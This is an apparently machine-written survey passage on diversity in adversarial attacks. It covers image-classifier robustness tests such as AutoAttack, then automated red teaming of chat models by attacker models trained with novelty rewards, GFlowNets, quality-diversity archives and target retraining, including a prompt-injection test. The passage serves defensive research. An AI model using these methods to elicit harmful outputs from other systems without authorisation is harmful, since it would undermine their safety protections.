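Jagatap and colleagues sample from this distribution with Langevin dynamics. Each step combines a move that raises the loss, a pull back towards the original image, and a random move. When the budget limits each pixel separately, they clip the changes instead of pulling the image back. On CIFAR-10, the resulting classifier was 57.23% accurate under 20-step PGD, compared with 56.80% for PGD training with early stopping. The difference is 43 images out of 10,000, and they chose the stopping point at which accuracy on the test images peaked.

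The ATENT experiments are also a weak test of variety, because they multiplied the random move by 0.001. In theory, this has the same effect as multiplying the exponent in the formula by a million, which puts almost all the probability on the strongest perturbations. The tested method was therefore close to ordinary PGD training.

### Better starting points for an attack

A tester who wants varied attacks usually runs PGD from several random points. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that these points differ in their pixels but get nearly the same scores from the classifier. For a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, the average distance between the score vectors of two random starting points was 0.38. Every run climbs the same loss from nearly the same scores, so many runs are likely to head for the same wrong class. This explains how restarts can end far apart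 in pixel space, as Mądry and colleagues found, and still repeat one kind of failure.

The remedy is to choose starting points that differ in their scores. For each restart, the method draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. It then moves the image in the direction that most increases the weighted sum of the scores:

$$v=\frac{\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}s(x)\big)}{\big\|\nabla_x\big(w^{\top}s(x)\big)\big\|_2}$$

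Here $w$ contains the weights and $s(x)$ the raw scores. For a photograph of a dog, weights of −0.9 for "dog", 0.1 for "wolf" and 0.8 for "cat" would move the image towards "cat". The weights drawn at the next restart might move it towards "wolf" instead. After two such steps, the attack switches to ordinary PGD.

These output-diversified starting points had an average score distance of 6.41, compared with 0.43 after two steps of plain PGD, so the variety came from the random weights rather than the extra steps. With 20 restarts and the same computation, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 46.06% under ordinary PGD to 44.45%. A carefully tuned PGD attack took 180,000 steps per image to reach 44.51%, while the new method used 400. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 43.5% to 42.3%, but on handwritten digits the difference was 0.1 points.

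The idea also helps when an attacker cannot see the target model's gradients. Tashiro and colleagues computed the directions on other trained classifiers and used them in a black-box attack. The attack then needed between a third and a half as many queries. Directions computed on untrained networks did not produce varied outputs on the target.

### Combining unlike attacks

New starting points do not help much if the attack itself fails on a particular model. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack:

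- The first is a version of PGD that starts with large steps. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
- The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

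The second attack is there because cross-entropy can fail when a classifier is very confident. If the probability of the correct class is almost 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The alternative loss is

$$\text{DLR}=-\frac{s_y-\max_{i\neq y}s_i}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}$$

where $s_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Scores of 10, 4 and 2, with the correct class first, give −0.75. Scores of 100, 40 and 20 also give −0.75, although the softmax probability of the correct class is now indistinguishable from 1. A model can therefore no longer defeat the attack just by having larger scores.

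AutoAttack scores each image by its worst result over the set of attacks $A$:

$$\text{worst-case accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{label}(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

Suppose two attacks each leave a classifier with 60% accuracy on 100 images:

| | Second attack fails | Second attack succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attack fails | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First attack succeeds | 15 | 25 | 40 |
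| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Each attack succeeds on 40 images, and 25 of these are the same for both. At least one attack succeeds on 55 images, so the worst-case accuracy is 45%. Accuracy under each attack alone is 60%, so the average and the lower of the two accuracies are also 60%. Depending on the overlap, the worst-case accuracy could have been anywhere from 20% to 60%.

In practice, combining attacks seldom makes such a large difference. The table shows four classifiers from the evaluation by Croce and Hein.

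| Classifier | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks work fairly well | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| Cross-entropy fails | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| FAB fails | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Strong attacks succeed on different images | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

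Among the non-random classifiers in the main results, accuracy under the combined attacks was never more than 2.2 points below accuracy under the best single attack. For classifiers with random components, the difference reached 3.8 points. Combining attacks is more useful as protection against choosing the wrong one, since three of the four attacks missed the best result by more than 50 points on at least one model. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the developers had reported for all but one of 49 models, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them.

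In recent work, measured accuracy still depends on the choice of attack. One classifier in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

Stronger successors to AutoAttack have lowered the accuracy of established defences only slightly further. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports that a newer attack lowered the accuracy of several models by another 0.04 to 0.33 points. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) tested an extended version of AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy by another 0.08 points but took more than five times the computation. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses an algorithm to choose a combination of AutoAttack's four attacks. A new kind of defence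 could still defeat all of these attacks, and Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test.

### Diversity or smoother training?

Dong and colleagues did not use AutoAttack, which would probably have given slightly lower scores. A classifier released by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.89% under Dong and colleagues' six attacks and 44.04% under AutoAttack. A similar drop would put the best ADT classifier just below 50%.

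That is well behind the current leaders. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack at the same budget. Their average robust accuracy was 53.4%. The best reached 75.3%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. The classifiers were still less accurate on clean images than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, by 7.6 points on average.

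Dong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Perturbations*, start from each PGD result, draw eight variations of the network's internal features, and train on the two that change its prediction most. A small network trained this way reached 52.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.68% for PGD training and 50.34% for the best earlier method they tested. However, their method also matches gradients and feature statistics between clean and attacked images, so variety may account for only part of the gain. Some of the altered features may not correspond to any image within the perturbation budget.

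It is hard to separate the effect of variety from that of smoothness. Dong and colleagues argue that diverse perturbations flatten the loss around each image, and they measured less curvature in ADT classifiers than in PGD-trained ones. But adding plain random noise to one perturbation would also flatten the loss. If $\xi$ is independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each pixel value, then for small $\sigma$

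$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[L(x+\delta+\xi)\big]\;\approx\;L(x+\delta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}\big(\nabla_x^2L(x+\delta)\big)$$

The noise averages to zero, so the gradient term disappears. The remaining term is proportional to the total curvature, so minimising the average loss also reduces the curvature. An entropy bonus that widens the Gaussian strengthens this effect, even if the distribution contains only one kind of attack.

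Other methods have improved robustness more without searching for several perturbations per image. For example, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the network's weights as well as its inputs during training to flatten the loss (*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, 2023). It flattens the loss with respect to the weights, not the pixels. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) lists AutoAttack accuracies of 46.26% for ordinary adversarial training and 54.04% for AWP. These figures come from different teams' training runs, so the gap of almost eight points is only approximate.

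Better training settings also removed much of ADT's advantage. When Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with early stopping and a different weight penalty, the best version's lead over PGD training under the 100-step attack shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8. The two generator versions' leads fell to 0.4 and 0.2 points. Some of ADT's original gain may therefore have come from reduced overfitting.

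There is also evidence that variety helps. With the same networks, training with a generator that made one perturbation per image gave a classifier 47.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD, compared with 51.3% for the Gaussian generator. But Dong and colleagues could not reproduce the published results of the single-perturbation method, so their version may have been weaker than the original. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) used more varied versions of the training images and gained 1 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 over a baseline that already used AWP and averaged the network's weights over training. This is a different kind of variety, but it shows that a smoothed classifier can still gain from more varied data.

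Training on varied perturbations does not make up for using weak attacks. *PRBench* (2025) includes a classifier trained on random perturbations, with extra weight on the most damaging ones. It was 63.7% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under adversarial attack, while a PGD-trained counterpart was about 18% to 22% accurate, depending on the attack. In the AutoAttack evaluation, a classifier that Jang and colleagues had trained against a generator of diverse attacks was 34.95% accurate, compared with 44.04% for the older PGD-trained model. Jang and colleagues' classifier was also less accurate on clean images, so the network itself may have been weaker.

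Diversity probably gave ADT a benefit of perhaps a point or less over a well-trained baseline, while smoothing and reduced overfitting explain much of the rest of its gain. A direct test would compare ADT with PGD training that adds random noise of the same spread to each perturbation, but Dong and colleagues don't report one.

### Accuracy across budgets and norms

These accuracies are all measured at one budget, but a classifier's accuracy depends on how much an attacker can change each image. With a perfect attack, the accuracy at budget $\varepsilon$ is the share of images that the classifier classifies correctly and that no perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ or less can make it misclassify. The table shows the ATENT classifier, which Jagatap and colleagues trained at 8/255, under two attacks.

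| Budget | 20-step PGD | ATENT used as an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.83% | 79.95% |
| 4/255 | 73.35% | 73.76% |
| 8/255 | 57.23% | 59.69% |
| 12/255 | 39.37% | 47.53% |

Accuracy under PGD fell by 16.1 points between 4/255 and 8/255, so for about 16% of images, the smallest adversarial perturbation that PGD could find lies in that range. Accuracy was still 39% at 12/255, which is beyond the classifier's training budget, so some of its robustness carried over to larger perturbations.

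The two attacks give similar results at 2/255 but differ by eight points at 12/255. A slowly falling curve can therefore mean that the attack is weak, not that the classifier is robust. With a perfect attack, accuracy never rises as the budget grows, and it must eventually reach zero. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* used this as a check and confirmed that its classifiers' accuracy fell smoothly to zero.

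Two classifiers can look equally robust at one perturbation limit and differ widely at another. Jagatap and colleagues compared PGD training with MMA, a method that tries to increase the distance between images and the decision boundary, using networks of the same size. When perturbations were limited to a Euclidean length of 0.5, accuracy was 66.7% with PGD training and 66.8% with MMA. At a limit of 1, it was 46.1% with PGD training and 37.2% with MMA.

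A training method that works at small budgets can also fail at larger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* trained classifiers with the one-step fast gradient sign method at several budgets. Their accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.7% at 2/255 and 61.6% at 4/255, but almost zero at 8/255. Accuracy on clean images was still 84.9%, so testing only on clean images would not have revealed the failure.

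Robustness carries over less reliably between norms, because they measure size in different ways. A Euclidean limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change a single pixel value by 0.5, about 16 times as much as a limit of 8/255 per value allows. But changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of 1.74, far over the Euclidean limit. Training within either limit therefore leaves out some perturbations that the other allows.

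*Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench classifiers trained on perturbations with a limit on how much each pixel could change. It reports that their worst-case accuracy across several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than their usual robust accuracy. Combining different attacks within one norm seldom lowered accuracy by more than two points, so a tester may find many more failures by varying the type of perturbation than by adding another attack of the same type.

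## Searching for varied attacks on language models

A chat model can fail in many more ways than an image classifier, which fails by choosing the wrong label. For example, a chat model might explain how to commit a crime or insult the user. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find such failures. Automated red teaming uses a second language model, the attacker, to write the prompts. The target model answers each prompt $x$, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The prompt's success score $S(x)$ is the average score over several answers.

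### Why the attacker repeats itself

Developers usually train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which makes a prompt more likely if it scores well. The usual objective is

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[S(x)]-\lambda\, D(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p$ is the attacker's distribution over prompts and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is its distribution before training. The KL divergence $D$ penalises the attacker for moving away from its original behaviour, which keeps the prompts readable.

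Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, give two reasons why the prompts lack variety. A reward for average success favours a single best prompt, as it does with triggers. The objective also rewards a repeated prompt as much as a new one, so an attacker that still samples at random can keep repeating a few old prompts. A larger $\lambda$ gives more variety but less success, because it keeps the attacker close to a model that was not good at attacking.

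*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) shows six prompts from an attacker trained with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. All six ask how to get into a secure network, and they use only two different wordings.

In theory, the penalty should prevent this. The optimal distribution under the objective has the same exponential form as the optimum for an entropy bonus, multiplied by $p_{\text{ref}}$, so prompts that are equally successful and equally natural are equally likely. But the attacker learns only from prompts it samples, and after an early success it samples few others, so part of the problem is that training stops short of the optimum.

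### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues add an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards, which compare each prompt with the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all prompts the attacker has written during training:

$$B_{\text{words}}(x)=-\sum_{n}\text{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x,n), \qquad B_{\text{meaning}}(x)=-\sum_{x'\in\mathcal{X}}\cos\big(\phi(x),\phi(x')\big)$$

SelfBLEU measures how many sequences of $n$ consecutive words a prompt shares with earlier ones. The embedding $\phi(x)$ is a vector that represents the prompt's meaning. Both novelty rewards compare a prompt with earlier ones, but an entropy bonus does not. An attacker that keeps alternating between two prompts still gets one bit of entropy on every draw, while its novelty rewards stay low.

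The attacker was a small version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. When it added a few words to film reviews to make another GPT-2 continue them offensively, it succeeded about as often as attackers without the new rewards and produced more varied prompts. Against two models trained to follow instructions, it succeeded more often than those attackers and its prompts were again more varied. On the film reviews, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but did not reduce the overlap in wording, while the novelty rewards helped more.

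The same small attacker also found 196 prompts to which Llama 2, a chat model with extensive safety training, gave answers that the judge rated as toxic. However, the four examples in the paper's main text are harmless questions with odd refusals. One answer denies that college football is a real activity, and the judge gives it a 51% probability of being toxic. At least some of the 196 therefore look like mistakes by the judge rather than toxic answers from Llama 2.

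At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the search into two steps. A language model first writes a long list of specific goals, each with a question for checking whether the target's answer meets it. The attacker then makes several attempts at each goal and can read its earlier ones. The reward for each attempt is a product:

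$$R = R_{\text{success}}\times R_{\text{example}}\times R_{\text{new}}\times R_{\text{length}}$$

The second factor keeps the first attempt close to an example written for that goal. The third rewards a change of style in later attempts. The fourth discourages long prompts, because attackers could otherwise appear more varied by adding irrelevant text. Because the factors are multiplied, a high value for one can't make up for a value near zero in another.

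To compare styles, the algorithm removes the part of each embedding that describes the goal, leaving $\phi_{\text{style}}$. The novelty factor is then

$$R_{\text{new}} = 1-\max_{x'}\cos\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(x),\phi_{\text{style}}(x')\big)$$

where $x'$ ranges over earlier attempts at the same goal. Using the closest earlier attempt, instead of a sum over all of them, makes a difference. Suppose two earlier prompts have embeddings at right angles. An exact repeat of one has a total similarity of 1, while a blend halfway between them has a total of 1.41, so a sum favours the repeat. Under the maximum, the repeat earns 0 and the blend earns 0.29. Hong and colleagues need their word-overlap reward to discourage such repeats.

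Beutel and colleagues tested attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. They counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the answer. Higher diversity scores mean less similar prompts.

| Attacker | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no further training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
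| Novelty rewards of Hong and colleagues | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Specific goals, trained on single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Specific goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rate with the older novelty rewards had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points over three training runs. Beutel and colleagues found the attacks produced with these rewards "fairly uniform to the human eye".

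Their own attackers had a different weakness. They often wrote whatever set off the moderation filter, regardless of the assigned goal. The success rate for getting an answer that met the specific goal was only 15% for the attacker trained on single attempts and 3% for those trained on several. The goals still helped, because plain reinforcement learning scored zero on this measure.

A second experiment avoided this conflict by judging only whether the target carried out the specific goal. It tested prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or other outside text that the target reads. The full method succeeded 35% of the time with a style diversity of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 for training on single attempts. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs.

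*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on differences in meaning from earlier prompts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues.

A more recent experiment at Nvidia had mixed results. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to attack other models for a range of stated goals, then tested it on goals it had not seen. They added a penalty for similarity to a fixed set of attacks the model had written before training. In one setting, the penalty slightly lowered success on familiar goals, raised it on unfamiliar ones and made successful attacks more varied. But when they added it to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals.

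The gain on unfamiliar goals may come from reduced overfitting. Without the penalty, success on some of these goals peaked early and then fell while success on familiar goals was still rising. The collapse may have resulted from the choice of weights, because Padmakumar and colleagues weighted success and dissimilarity equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights. The penalty also compares new attacks only with the fixed set, so an attacker could avoid it by repeating one unusual prompt.

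### Sampling attacks in proportion to reward

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, replace the goal of a high average score with a target distribution. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applied them to attack prompts after finding that existing methods either collapsed or failed to produce effective attacks, even with explicit novelty terms. The attacker should produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward:

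$$p(x)=\frac{R(x)}{Z}, \qquad R(x)=p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{S(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. This is the same distribution that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty should reach, but the training method is different. It minimises the trajectory balance loss:

$$L(x)=\big(\log Z+\log p(x)-\log R(x)\big)^2$$

The "trajectory" is the sequence of tokens that makes up the prompt. A language model gives each token a probability, and multiplying these gives the prompt's probability, $p(x)$. Estimating entropy therefore doesn't require a second network, whereas it did for image triggers. The sum of the rewards of all possible prompts, $Z$, has too many terms to compute, so training treats $\log Z$ as an extra parameter to learn. If the loss is zero for every prompt, each prompt's probability is exactly proportional to its reward.

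The loss applies to any prompt, whether or not the current attacker generated it, so training can reuse successful prompts stored in a replay buffer. This helps the attacker retain approaches it has stopped sampling. A second phase, called smoothing, collects the successful prompts and trains the attacker to imitate them.

The temperature $\lambda$ controls attack strength, with lower values favoring stronger prompts. If two equally natural prompts score 0.9 and 0.5, the stronger is 1.5 times as likely to be sampled at $\lambda = 1$, 55 times as likely at 0.1, and about 3,000 times as likely at 0.05. Unlike a success threshold, the temperature never excludes weak prompts. If there are a thousand of them for every strong one, they still make up most of the samples at $\lambda = 0.1$.

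The factor $p_{\text{ref}}$ can outweigh success, so an effective attack in unusual language may almost never appear. At $\lambda = 0.1$, raising the score from 0 to 1 multiplies the reward by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. But if each token in a 15-token prompt is a third as likely as its counterpart in a more ordinary prompt, the reward falls by a factor of about 14 million.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) ran a small study at the Turkish telecoms company Turkcell, *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*. They first trained an attacker to imitate existing attacks, then applied GFlowNet training and smoothing. The attack success rate rose from 8% to 79%, while the average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54. English attacks developed on the 4-billion-parameter version of a model worked nearly as well on the 12-billion-parameter version, but Turkish attacks were much less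 effective there. The researchers attribute this to the Turkish prompts being more similar to each other, though the larger model may simply handle Turkish better.

### Removing the unstable constant

GFlowNets can still collapse. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute this partly to poor estimates of $Z$. Suppose only two prompts exist, with rewards of 3 and 1, so the true $Z$ is 4. An attacker that produces them 75% and 25% of the time already matches their rewards and needs no correction. But if the current estimate of $Z$ is 0.4, the expression inside the square is −2.3 for both prompts. Each update then pushes up the probability of whichever prompt is in the batch, whatever its reward.

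The repair compares two prompts at a time:

$$L(x_1,x_2)=\left[\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right]^2$$

$Z$ is the same for both prompts, so it cancels. This does not change the optimum. If $f(x)=\log p(x)-\log R(x)$, the average loss over independent pairs is twice the variance of $f$. The loss is therefore zero only if $f$ is the same for every prompt the attacker can produce, which makes the probabilities proportional to the rewards. Comparing every pair in a batch adds little computation because each prompt still passes through the models only once.

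Kwon and colleagues also ignore pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the target's answers and the judge's scores vary randomly. They replace $p_{\text{ref}}$ with a filter that gives a prompt no reward if its least likely tokens are too improbable on average. Without some such limit, the attacker learns to write gibberish, which the judge often scores at 0.2 or 0.3.

They tested 1,024 prompts from each method against the small chat model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and grouped similar successful prompts, counting each group as one distinct attack. PPO is a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

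| Method | Success | Distinct attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |

Replacing $p_{\text{ref}}$ with the filter accounted for about half of the improvement, raising the number of distinct attacks from 14 to 67 with the original loss. Switching to the pairwise loss then raised it to 108, and ignoring near-equal pairs raised it to 121. With $p_{\text{ref}}$ still in place, the pairwise loss raised the number only from 14 to 20.

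The repair does not solve the problem of finding attacks in the first place. The proof assumes that the attacker gives every prompt a positive probability, but in practice a kind of attack that it almost never samples contributes almost nothing to the loss. *DiveR-CT* calls this a "chicken and egg" dilemma, because a GFlowNet's training does not reward it for looking for kinds of attack it hasn't yet found.

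### Archives and specialised attackers

Quality-diversity search makes the missing kinds of attack visible by naming them in advance. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) keeps an archive of prompts in a grid, with one axis for the type of harm and another for the style of attack, such as role play or slang. The search repeats four steps:

1. Pick a prompt from the archive and a cell of the grid to aim for.
2. Ask a language model to rewrite the prompt to fit that cell.
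3. Send the new prompt to the target.
4. Keep the new prompt if a judge prefers its result to that of the cell's current occupant.

*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that an attack that works for one kind of harm may need only small changes to work for another, so a prompt can move between cells. Prompts compete only within a cell, so one strong attack can't replace every other kind.

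One run of Rainbow Teaming can produce hundreds of attacks, but the search takes a lot of computation, and both the categories and the size of the grid are fixed. In the Stable-GFlowNet experiment, Rainbow Teaming produced 33 distinct attacks with a success rate of 66%. It found more kinds of attack than the original GFlowNet, but its attacks succeeded less often.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, combine an archive with trained attackers. Their grid has 14 types of harm and 11 styles, which makes 154 cells. They divide the styles among four attackers, and in each training step an attacker receives a type of harm $c$ and one of its styles $s$. Its reward is

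$$r(c,s,x)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,p(c\mid x,y)\;p(s\mid x)\;r(x,y)\,\big]$$

where $y$ is the target's answer, $r(x,y)$ is the judge's harm score, and the other two factors are the probabilities that the attack has the requested type and style. An attack with a harm score of 0.9 earns only 0.09 if the judge gives the requested style a probability of 0.1, even if the type is certain. Every 400 steps, the attackers take turns claiming the remaining style that they produce most often. The archive also serves as a replay buffer with a separate store for each cell.

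The table shows the share of cells with at least one prompt for three target models. The specialised attackers are trained with a GFlowNet.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| One GFlowNet attacker | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Four specialised attackers | 96% | 98% | 98% |

A filled cell may contain an unsuccessful attack. Wang and colleagues also report the sum of the harm scores over the archive. On Llama, this was 102.2 for the specialised attackers and 80.2 for the single GFlowNet. Dividing each sum by the number of filled cells gives about 0.7, so the specialised attackers had a higher total because they filled more cells, not because their attacks were stronger on average.

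They also had an advantage because they were trained for the same categories that the test counted. They kept their lead when a different model relabelled the styles. However, much of the benefit may come from requesting a category rather than from dividing the work among attackers. A single model, trained only to imitate example attacks of a requested type and style, already covered 75% to 83% of the grid. On Gemma, two specialised attackers covered 96% and eight covered 98%, but the comparison did not include a single attacker trained with the same reward.

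Training took about 48 hours, compared with 112 for the single GFlowNet. Both methods used the same number of queries to the target, but the four attackers can train in parallel.

This mixture solves a different problem from MESA, which divides its generators by success threshold and can leave them all in the same cluster. If a checkerboard and its inverse both work as triggers, dividing the generators by the colour of the centre pixel would send one to each. But this works only if someone knows a useful feature beforehand, and language attacks also need a judge that can recognise each style. Dividing by threshold requires no categories and can retain weaker attacks, which an archive discards once a cell is full of stronger ones. A defender could use both methods by training at several thresholds within each category.

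### Retraining the target during the search

Active Attacks, the method of Yun and colleagues, needs neither a list of styles nor a measure of novelty. It changes the target so that old attacks stop earning a reward:

1. Train an attacker against the target and save every prompt whose harm score passes a threshold.
2. After a fixed number of steps, instruct the target to refuse each saved prompt, and train it on these refusals.
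3. Reset the attacker to its original state and empty its replay buffer.
4. Repeat against the retrained target.

The attacker finds easy attacks first and has to look for harder ones in later rounds. The reset keeps it from specialising further in an approach that no longer works. After five rounds, the variety of the prompts stopped increasing. A final attacker then learns to imitate the successful prompts from all rounds.

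A novelty reward depends on the chosen similarity measure, whereas retraining the target lowers the reward for every prompt it now refuses, including prompts that look quite different from the saved ones. But if the target learns to refuse a whole topic after a few examples, the search will miss other attacks on that topic that would have worked on the original model.

In the published samples, Active Attacks found prompts in 6 of the judge's 11 hazard categories. Samples from PPO with novelty rewards and from an ordinary GFlowNet each fell into a single category, although their embeddings were fairly far apart. Not all the new categories contain serious failures, since the example for "specialised advice" is an ordinary medical question about tetanus.

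The extra variety made the attacks slightly less successful. On average over four original target models, 89% of the prompts from Active Attacks worked, compared with 97% for the ordinary GFlowNet. Retraining the target added only 1 hour and 18 minutes to more than 22 hours of GFlowNet training.

### Does varied attack data make models safer?

To test this, Yun and colleagues trained copies of each original target to refuse 1,024 prompts from one method, then attacked the copies with prompts from the other methods. The table shows the share of attacks that the models resisted, averaged over the four targets.

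| Source of the refusal training | REINFORCE attacks | PPO with novelty attacks | GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 18% | 3% | 11% |
| REINFORCE | 100% | 83% | 63% | 45% |
| PPO with novelty | 87% | 100% | 61% | 51% |
| GFlowNet | 93% | 84% | 98% | 72% |
| Active Attacks | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Models trained on a narrow range of attacks remained vulnerable to many others. Those trained on REINFORCE attacks resisted those attacks almost perfectly but failed against more than half of the prompts from Active Attacks. Novelty rewards hardly helped. The first two columns allow a fair comparison of the two GFlowNet methods because they contain attacks that neither used for training. On average, models resisted 88% of these attacks after ordinary GFlowNet training and 99.6% after Active Attacks.

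The paper's headline figure, an increase in success from 0.07% to 31.28%, is easy to misread because the two rates come from differently trained copies of one target model. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, and GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a copy trained on Active Attacks prompts.

The varied prompts also helped protect other models. Prompts collected from a target with 1.5 billion parameters raised the resistance of nine other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, to at least 97%. A developer may therefore be able to run the compute-intensive search on a small model.

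*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* reported that safety training on GFlowNet attacks protects models against attackers trained with other reinforcement learning methods. Kwon and colleagues later ran a similar test with more sources of training data. They found that more distinct attacks do not guarantee a better defence. Jailbreak-R1 in the table is a larger attacker that they used without retraining it on this target.

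| Source of the refusal training | Distinct attacks before training | GFlowNet success afterwards | Stable-GFlowNet success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 18 | 4.7% | 22.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 64.1% | 83.2% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 19.9% | 56.3% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 0.03% | 0.75% |

Training on the GFlowNet's 18 distinct attacks gave better protection against Stable-GFlowNet than training on the 33 from Rainbow Teaming or the 75 from Jailbreak-R1. One reason may be that most GFlowNet prompts worked on this target, while only 7% of those from Jailbreak-R1 did. Another is that the two GFlowNet attackers start from the same model and learn from the same judge, so their prompts probably have more in common. Yun and colleagues' results have a similar limitation, because their trained attackers share a base model and a judge. The "unseen" attacks in these tests come from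 another search method, so a model that resists them will not necessarily resist a person with a new idea.

The high resistance rates were also measured with prompts developed against the original targets. An attacker trained against the repaired model might find new weaknesses, as happened after each early round of Active Attacks.

Refusal training could also make a model less useful. Yun and colleagues found little change on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, but those tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests. The search sometimes counts an ordinary question, such as the one about tetanus, as an attack, and the training then teaches the model to refuse it.

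Of the other studies, Hong and colleagues, Beutel and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues measure only the attacks, while Padmakumar and colleagues leave defensive training to future work. It is therefore unknown whether training on attacks that fill nearly all of a 154-cell grid protects a model better than training on a GFlowNet's less evenly spread attacks.

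## Measuring diversity and its loss during training

Studies of trained attackers measure diversity in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare. Some measures compare the wording of prompts, while others compare their meaning or count the strategies they use. The same set of prompts can look varied on one measure and repetitive on another. Whether training appears to make an attacker's prompts less diverse can therefore depend on the measure, and also on how successful the attacks are.

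### What the common measures count

The average pairwise distance compares the prompts' embeddings. For $n$ prompts it is

$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x_i),\phi(x_j))\big)$$

A lower Self-BLEU score means more varied wording, but papers define the score differently. Wang and colleagues describe a version that compares each prompt with a set of earlier prompts, while *PersonaTeaming* (2026) compares prompts in pairs and counts only single words. The near-duplicate share is the fraction of prompts whose embeddings almost match another prompt's, for example with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

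Counting strategies requires a list of categories. Quality-diversity searches count how many archive cells are filled. Strategy entropy also accounts for how often each strategy appears. If the entropy is $H$ bits, the effective number of strategies is $2^H$, which is how many equally common strategies would give the same entropy. An attacker that uses one strategy for 97 prompts and three others once each fills four cells, but its effective number of strategies is only 1.2.

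Token entropy describes the attacker rather than a set of prompts. It is the entropy of the attacker's next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in a prompt.

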